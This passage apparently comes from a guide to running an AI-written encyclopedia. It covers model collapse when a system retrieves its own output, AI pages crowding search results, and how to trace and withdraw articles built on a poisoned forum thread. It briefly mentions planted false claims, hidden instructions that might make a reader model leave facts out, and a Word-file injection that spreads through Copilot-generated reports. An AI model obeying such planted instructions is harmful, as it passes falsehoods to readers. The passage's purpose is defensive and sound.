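Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when a model repeatedly reads its own work. A model answered a question ten times from a set of real web pages. The researchers turned some of its answers into articles, gave it those articles as sources and asked again. In 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. For questions about the best products or people, this meant all ten named exactly the same ones. When asked for the best video games, the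 model named *Half-Life* in all ten of its first answers but in none in the tenth round.

When the researchers replaced a single source with an article the model had written, 23 per cent of one group of questions collapsed in this way, compared with 29 per cent when they replaced every source. The models also cited their own articles disproportionately often.

The simulations probably overstate the speed of the process, because nobody else published anything new while they ran. They also measured sameness, not error. But if the process can drop *Half-Life* at random, it could also drop a safety recall or make a false figure permanent.

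Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal contamination. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), AI-written pages made up 67 per cent of a collection but more than 80 per cent of the search results, while answer accuracy stayed stable.

The owner can't simply exclude all AI-written pages. Druck and Smith estimate, using a detection program, that 42.7 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were at least partly AI-generated. The encyclopedia's own articles are much easier to exclude, because the pipeline can block its own website and compare every downloaded page with an archive of everything it has published. A marker in each article, such as a content credential or an article number, also helps identify exact copies.

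Rewritten copies are harder to catch. If rewriting removes markers as often as it removed trigger strings in the tests, few markers will survive, but most of the claims will. The pipeline therefore also has to compare names, numbers and quotations, as it does for copied news stories. If a figure appears on other sites only after the encyclopedia published it, those sites should not count as independent support unless they show their own evidence. To check the dates, the owner can look for older versions of the pages in a public web archive and in the snapshots from before the first edition.

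### One bad thread and 140 articles

For the rest of this example, the owner lets several articles use the same source page. The pipeline reads a forum thread on household plumbing for 140 articles, and 60 of them cite it. The owner later learns that somebody planted a false claim in the thread.

The owner can learn of a bad source from a reader's complaint or from the forum's moderators, or can have a program revisit the source pages every month. It is better for the program to check whether the quotations behind the articles' claims are still there than to compare page digests, which would raise an alarm whenever a page changed its menu. A person can then look into any quotations that have disappeared.

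The owner blocks the thread so that no new article uses it, then searches the provenance records for its address. A search by digest alone could miss articles that used a snapshot from another day. The program should also search all stored snapshots for the false claim, since the attacker may have planted it elsewhere.

If the records list only the cited sources, this search finds 60 articles and misses 80. An uncited page can still affect an article, because the writer may have repeated the false claim without a citation or left out a true fact that the thread seemed to contradict. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), 61 per cent of AI search responses drew on more relevant websites than they cited. Some systems also hide the pages they visited, so the owner needs the pipeline's own download program to record them.

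The search also has to follow contamination from one encyclopedia article to another. Suppose some of the 10,000 articles are overviews, such as "Household plumbing", which the pipeline writes from its other articles. The program adds the affected articles to its list of bad sources, finds everything that used them, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The table's overview counts are assumptions.

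| | Records list cited pages only | Records list every page read |
|---|---|---|
| Articles made from the thread | 60 | 140 |
| Overviews made from those articles | 15 | 35 |
| Overviews made from those overviews | 2 | 6 |
| Total found | 77 | 181 |
| Time to check them at 20 minutes each | 26 hours | 60 hours |

The shorter list saves 34 hours of work but leaves 104 suspect articles online. If each gets 1,000 views a month, together they would get 624,000 views before the next edition.

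Not all 181 articles will be wrong. In the two-stage pipeline, only a reader model receives the thread, and the owner can look up which claims it passed on to the writer model. Suppose the false claim reached the writer for 90 of the 140 articles. If the thread contained nothing worse than that claim, a program can clear the other 50. If it also contained a hidden instruction, the reader model may have left something out, and somebody has to check all 140. A single-prompt pipeline has no such records, so every article that used the thread remains suspect.

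An article that could injure someone should come down at once, with a notice in its place. The others can stay up for a few hours with a warning while the pipeline regenerates them. The claim records from the other source pages are still good, so the program only has to delete the thread's records and run the writer again, which takes at most 140 calls for the first group. It has to finish those articles before it starts on the overviews, or the overviews will repeat the old text. Each new version needs the usual review, including a comparison with the old one, because a fresh draft can drop a sentence unrelated to the thread.

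Old copies can survive in several places. The web host may keep copies of each page on machines around the world, and the site's own search function may store extracts. The owner should clear these, then download the page from an outside connection to check that the new text appears. Search engines keep their own copies, so the owner must ask them to crawl the page again. The pipeline must also delete the bad claim records from its own storage, or the next edition may use them.

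Other publishers and developers also need to know about the error. The owner can publish a machine-readable list of withdrawn articles that gives each article's address, digest and false claim. Listing the claim helps identify rewritten copies, which have different addresses and digests. Sites that copied the text can then correct it, and developers can leave it out of their next training set. A recall cannot remove the claim from models that have already learned it. Chen and colleagues point out that a search engine can drop a harmful link, but a trained model keeps what it learned even after the original page has gone.

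Infected documents need the same kind of search. In the Word attack, deleting the original file doesn't remove the instructions from reports that already contain them, so an organisation has to find every document that Copilot made from that file.

### Three ways to correct a page

The owner can replace the text silently, replace it with a visible note, or leave the original unchanged and attach a correction.

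| Form of correction | What a returning reader learns | What a program gets when it rereads the page |
|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | Nothing about the error | The correct text, with no sign that older copies are wrong |
| Visible correction at the same address | What changed and when | The correct text, and a reason to replace older copies |
| Unchanged original with a notice | That the article was wrong, if they notice the notice | The false text, perhaps without the notice |

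Silent replacement is fine for a spelling mistake but not for the false lead figure. The people who most need that correction, such as someone who has already bought the filter and returns to check the article, would get no notice that the figure was wrong. Comparing digests would show that the page has changed, but not whether the change corrected a dangerous error or only reworded a sentence.

The Machine Herald publishes each correction as a new article and leaves the original unchanged except for a prominent notice that links to the correction. This makes it hard for the site to hide its mistakes, which is valuable for a news archive.

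Leaving a false article online with a correction notice is riskier when the readers are machines than when they are people. The false text stays at its old address, and its digest and signature remain valid. Text extraction might discard the notice as part of the page's layout, and a program that keeps only the best-matching passages could drop it too. A search might also return the original without the correction. The publisher could reduce these risks by recording the withdrawal in a signed list that other programs check before they use an article.

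Visible correction suits an encyclopedia better, because readers expect its articles to be current. The new text should replace the old at the same address, with a dated note at the top. The note should not repeat the false claim, because a program that splits the page into pieces could separate the claim from its denial. For example, "An earlier version overstated how much lead this filter removes" is safer than a note that gives the 99 per cent figure.

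The owner should still keep the old version for anyone who wants to investigate the error. It can go on a separate page marked for exclusion from search results. Some crawlers ignore such markings, so every paragraph should start with "withdrawn", which is then likely to stay with any passage a program copies.
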